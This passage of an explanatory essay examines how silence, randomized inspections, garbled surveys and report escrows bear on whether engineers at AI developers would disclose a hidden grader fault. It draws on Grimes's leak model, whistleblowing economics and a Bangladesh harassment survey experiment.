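What public silence shows also depends on who would receive a report. A journalist may hear nothing even though an engineer has reported the fault in confidence to California's Attorney General. If the fault initially has a 10% chance of being real, and 20 people would each have a 10% chance of reporting it within a year, a year of public silence lowers the chance that it is real to about 5.3% when only a third of reports become public, compared with 1.3% when all of them do.

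Additional years of silence are weaker evidence than the formula implies. If each of 20 people had a constant 2% chance of disclosing each year, five years of silence would lower the 10% to about 1.5%. But someone who has kept quiet for four years is probably inclined to keep quiet, or has a reason to, so the fifth year adds less evidence than the first.

### How long do secrets last?

The 2% and 10% above are guesses. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the figure from real secrets. He wanted to show that scientists could not have faked the moon landings or be hiding a cure for cancer, because too many people would have to keep quiet. His model gives the chance L that a secret shared by N people has leaked after t years, if each has a probability p of exposing it in a year, deliberately or by accident:

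L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]).

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that did come out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM programme, which spied on internet users; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

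| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

Even at the highest of these rates, 20 people would have only about a 0.5% chance of leaking a secret within a year, so a year of silence would lower the 10% to 9.96%. At the lowest rate, Grimes calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure. The model supports the argument that "somebody would have talked" for plots that need hundreds of thousands of people, but gives it almost no support for a reinforcement-learning team.

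Grimes meant the rates to be too low, though. He counted every member of the NSA's staff, most of whom would not have known about PRISM, because a larger headcount gives a lower rate and makes his case against conspiracy theories harder to prove. The FBI scandal included misleading evidence from hair analysts, of whom there were 28. If only those 28 had known about the whole affair, the same calculation would give an annual leak rate of about 0.44% per person, 18 times as high, and 20 people would have about an 8% chance of leaking a secret within a year.

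Other objections point in the opposite direction. All three secrets came out, and a sample that leaves out unexposed secrets will tend to make people look more talkative than they are. Grimes acknowledges this possible bias but thinks his other choices more than make up for it, which nobody can check because there is no list of secrets that were kept.

The model also treats leaks as independent events. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper in which Grimes applied the model to COVID-19, keeps that assumption, so it doesn't account for a shared deterrent. The term in square brackets can't exceed 1, so the formula oddly implies that even a secret shared by a million people would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. This limit hardly affects small groups.

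In a *Correction* (2016), Grimes explained that his original formula is wrong when the number of people who know a secret changes over time. Under that formula, the chance that the secret had come out could fall as conspirators died. His main results assumed a constant number, so the error doesn't affect them.

Grimes suggests that secrets last more because few people know them than because those people are unusually loyal. This is probably the most useful lesson for a claim about graders. An investigator should spend more effort finding out how many people could have seen the grader's input than guessing how brave they are.

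### Why acting on every report can silence people

If a regulator inspects a company only after someone has reported it, the company can infer from any inspection that it has an informer. The economists Chassang and Padró i Miquel study this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*. Their model has a principal who can intervene, an agent who may be misbehaving, and a monitor who knows whether the agent is misbehaving and could report it. Here these could be a regulator, a developer and an engineer.

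The developer can threaten to punish the engineer if the regulator intervenes. If the regulator intervenes only in response to reports, the threat keeps the engineer quiet, no inspection comes, and the developer never has to punish anyone. A regulator whose interventions depend too closely on reports can therefore end up receiving no reports.

The remedy is to make an intervention reveal less about whether someone reported. Suppose a regulator oversees 100 training runs and insiders have reported problems with 10 of them. The regulator checks half of the reported runs and a random tenth of the other 90, which makes 5 + 9 = 14 checks. A developer that is checked can then infer only a 36% chance (5/14) that somebody reported the run. Staying silent also becomes less safe, because an inspection may come anyway and the employer may suspect an engineer who reported nothing. Both effects make reporting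 less risky relative to staying silent.

Leaving half the reports unchecked is a troubling drawback. In its account of the theory, *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-stage way to leave fewer unchecked. The principal starts with little enforcement and makes each intervention less revealing until people are willing to report. It then increases enforcement without making interventions more revealing. In the example, the regulator could move to checking all 10 reported runs and 18 of the others. Of those 28 checks, 10 would follow a report, so the share would still be 36%.

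The theory has limits in this setting. Random checks need staff, and the regulator has to tell companies that it makes them, or they will keep assuming that an informer prompted each one. The checks also hide only whether anyone reported a run, not who could have done so. If just three people knew about the run's grader, a 36% chance that one of them reported it may still be enough to make an engineer's life unpleasant. And a regulator who hears of an imminent danger can't decide at random whether to check.

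### Surveys that hide individual answers

The same idea works for surveys. A board could ask its engineers, "Do you know of a run in which a grader received the chain of thought, contrary to our published statement?" An engineer who does know may still answer no, in case someone traces the answer.

In a garbled survey, the software records every "yes" as "yes" but turns a random share g of the "no" answers into "yes" as well. A recorded "yes" then proves nothing about the individual. Yet the board can still estimate how many people meant it. If a share p answer yes, the share recorded as yes is

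y = p + g(1 − p),

and rearranging this gives

p = (y − g)/(1 − g).

Suppose the software flips 20% of the "no" answers and the board sees 28% of all answers recorded as "yes". Then p = (0.28 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.10, so about 10% of the engineers said they knew of such a run. Only 10 of every 28 recorded "yes" answers are genuine, or about 36%, the same share as in the inspections example and for the same reason.

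The idea goes back to the 1960s, when researchers asked people to roll a die in private and say "yes" regardless of the truth if it landed on certain numbers. Respondents control the noise under this method, and many cheat by saying "no" when the roll required a "yes". If everybody does this, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. Boudreau and colleagues call the newer method hard garbling, because the software makes the switch and the respondent can't prevent it. The drawback is that respondents have to trust whoever runs the survey to do what they promised.

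### The experiment in Bangladesh

Boudreau and colleagues tested hard garbling at two plants of a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. They asked workers by phone whether, in the past year, their line supervisor had threatened them, physically harmed them or sexually harassed them. They reached 2,245 workers, or 63% of those they called, and randomly assigned them to nine versions of the survey. Some versions asked the questions directly, and others changed 20% of the "no" answers to "yes". They also tested whether workers would report more if the interviewer first chatted with them about family and hobbies, or if the survey didn't ask for their team and supervisor.

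In the standard version, 9.9% of workers reported threats, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. Garbling raised these figures by 45%, 290% and 271%. Friendly conversation and leaving out the team had no clear effect. The next table pools all versions of each kind and adds the share of workers whose cases would have reached the company through its own reporting channels.

| Type of harassment | Company's own channels | Direct question | Garbled question |
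|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 3.7% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual | 1.9% | 2.8% | 7.7% |

A manager who relied on those channels would have learned of about a quarter of the sexual harassment that workers were willing to report under garbling. A quiet hotline may therefore give a board false reassurance.

The extra "yes" answers might have come from confusion, since garbling is harder to explain than a plain question. The researchers asked two comprehension questions, and about 9% of workers got at least one wrong. When the researchers counted every harassment report from those workers as a "no", garbling still raised reporting of each type of harassment by 3.6 to 3.8 percentage points. The reassuring script might also have made people more open in general. But all workers then answered another sensitive question without garbling, and those who had just had the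 garbled questions were no more likely to say yes. Boudreau and colleagues still accept that they can't fully separate the effect of the garbling from that of the reassurance.

The researchers who ran the experiment had no independent record of what supervisors had done. They assumed that workers didn't invent complaints, which seems reasonable where complaining carries a stigma but would be riskier at an AI company in the middle of a dispute over safety. The workers were also describing things that had happened to them, whereas an engineer could sincerely misread reward code. So the experiment is good evidence that deniability brings out answers people would otherwise withhold, but much weaker evidence about how accurate an engineer's answer would be.

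### A team of 50

The formula works well for a large workforce, but small groups are a problem. The random flipping gives the estimate a standard error of roughly

√[g(1 − p) / ((1 − g)n)],

where n is the number of people surveyed. With g = 0.2, p = 0.10 and n = 50, this is about 6.7 percentage points. The true figure is 10%, but the survey could easily give anything from zero to 23%.

If five of the 50 engineers say yes, the software should change about nine of the other 45 answers to yes, for a total of 14. By chance it might change only five, and the board would estimate that nobody knew of a faulty run. Or it might change 13, and the board would estimate that 20% knew. The total would be off by four or more in about one survey in five. With 5,000 respondents, the standard error would be only 0.7 points, but most of them would never have seen a grader's input.

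Boudreau and colleagues reduce the error by fixing the number of flips, a method they call blocking. The software picks exactly 10 of the 50 people in advance and records "yes" for them whatever they say. The only remaining uncertainty is how many of the five genuine "yes" answers came from those 10, so the standard error falls to about 2.1 points.

But blocking weakens the protection. If only one engineer knows about the fault, the total will be 11 unless the software picked that engineer, and anyone who sees an 11 knows that somebody gave a genuine "yes". If the individual records leak, the employer has 11 suspects instead of 50. Ordinary garbling would protect the engineer better, but the board would probably learn nothing.

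Boudreau and colleagues point out that such noisy answers can justify only mild responses. A company might reasonably send a supervisor on a training course because of them, but not dismiss the supervisor. For graders, a mild response takes little effort and is useful. A board whose survey suggests that anyone knows of a faulty run can order a search of the logs without finding out who answered.

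### Holding a report until a second one arrives

Some insiders would speak if they knew they weren't alone. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, propose letting people deposit a report with a trusted intermediary, who passes it to the authorities only if at least one other person makes an allegation against the same target. This reduces what Ayres and Unkovic call the first-mover disadvantage, the extra risk of speaking first. Their main example is sexual harassment, but they also discuss whistleblowing at companies and in government.

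Psst, a nonprofit, runs an encrypted "safe" where tech employees, including AI staff, can leave information until others report similar concerns. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, which built tools for the safe, explains in *Selfhood in the Shadows* that the system first verifies that the person works at the company, then keeps the report encrypted until enough others arrive about the same company and subject. Semafor reported in August 2025, in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, that Psst had five employees and a network of lawyers.

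TIME describes a planned version in which AI models would match the reports, and a human lawyer would read a report only after a match. That would protect confidentiality better, but it is unclear whether the federal trade-secret immunity, which covers confidential disclosures to a lawyer, would cover a file that no lawyer has opened.

An escrow that releases a report only when a second one matches it can't help when only one person knows. Boudreau and colleagues found that in teams where at least one worker reported sexual harassment under garbling, there was only about an 8% chance that a second did. They conclude that escrows are unlikely to help such isolated victims, and that a rule requiring two complaints would miss most cases. The 8% figure probably makes victims look more isolated than they are, because the calculation used about seven workers per team and the average team had 53.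 Still, an engineer who is the only person to have read a particular grader's logs might wait forever for a match. It would be sensible to deposit such a report with an instruction to release it after six months even if no match arrives.

Matching reports don't always corroborate each other. Two engineers who read the same Slack message could each deposit a report of it. People may also report because they expect others to. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, model accusers who face an offender who has a lot to lose from conviction. Each accuser is more willing to report if others will too, and in the model the reports can end up carrying almost no information about whether the offence took place. One of their remedies is to reduce the punishment. A regulator could apply a similar idea by treating two matching reports as a reason to request the grader's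 logs, and deciding whether to impose a fine only after reading them.

These accounts include no example of an AI developer that garbles its staff surveys or runs its own escrow. An engineer can use Psst without the employer's cooperation, but a garbled survey is harder to run from outside because it has to reach most of the team, which would usually require the developer's staff list.
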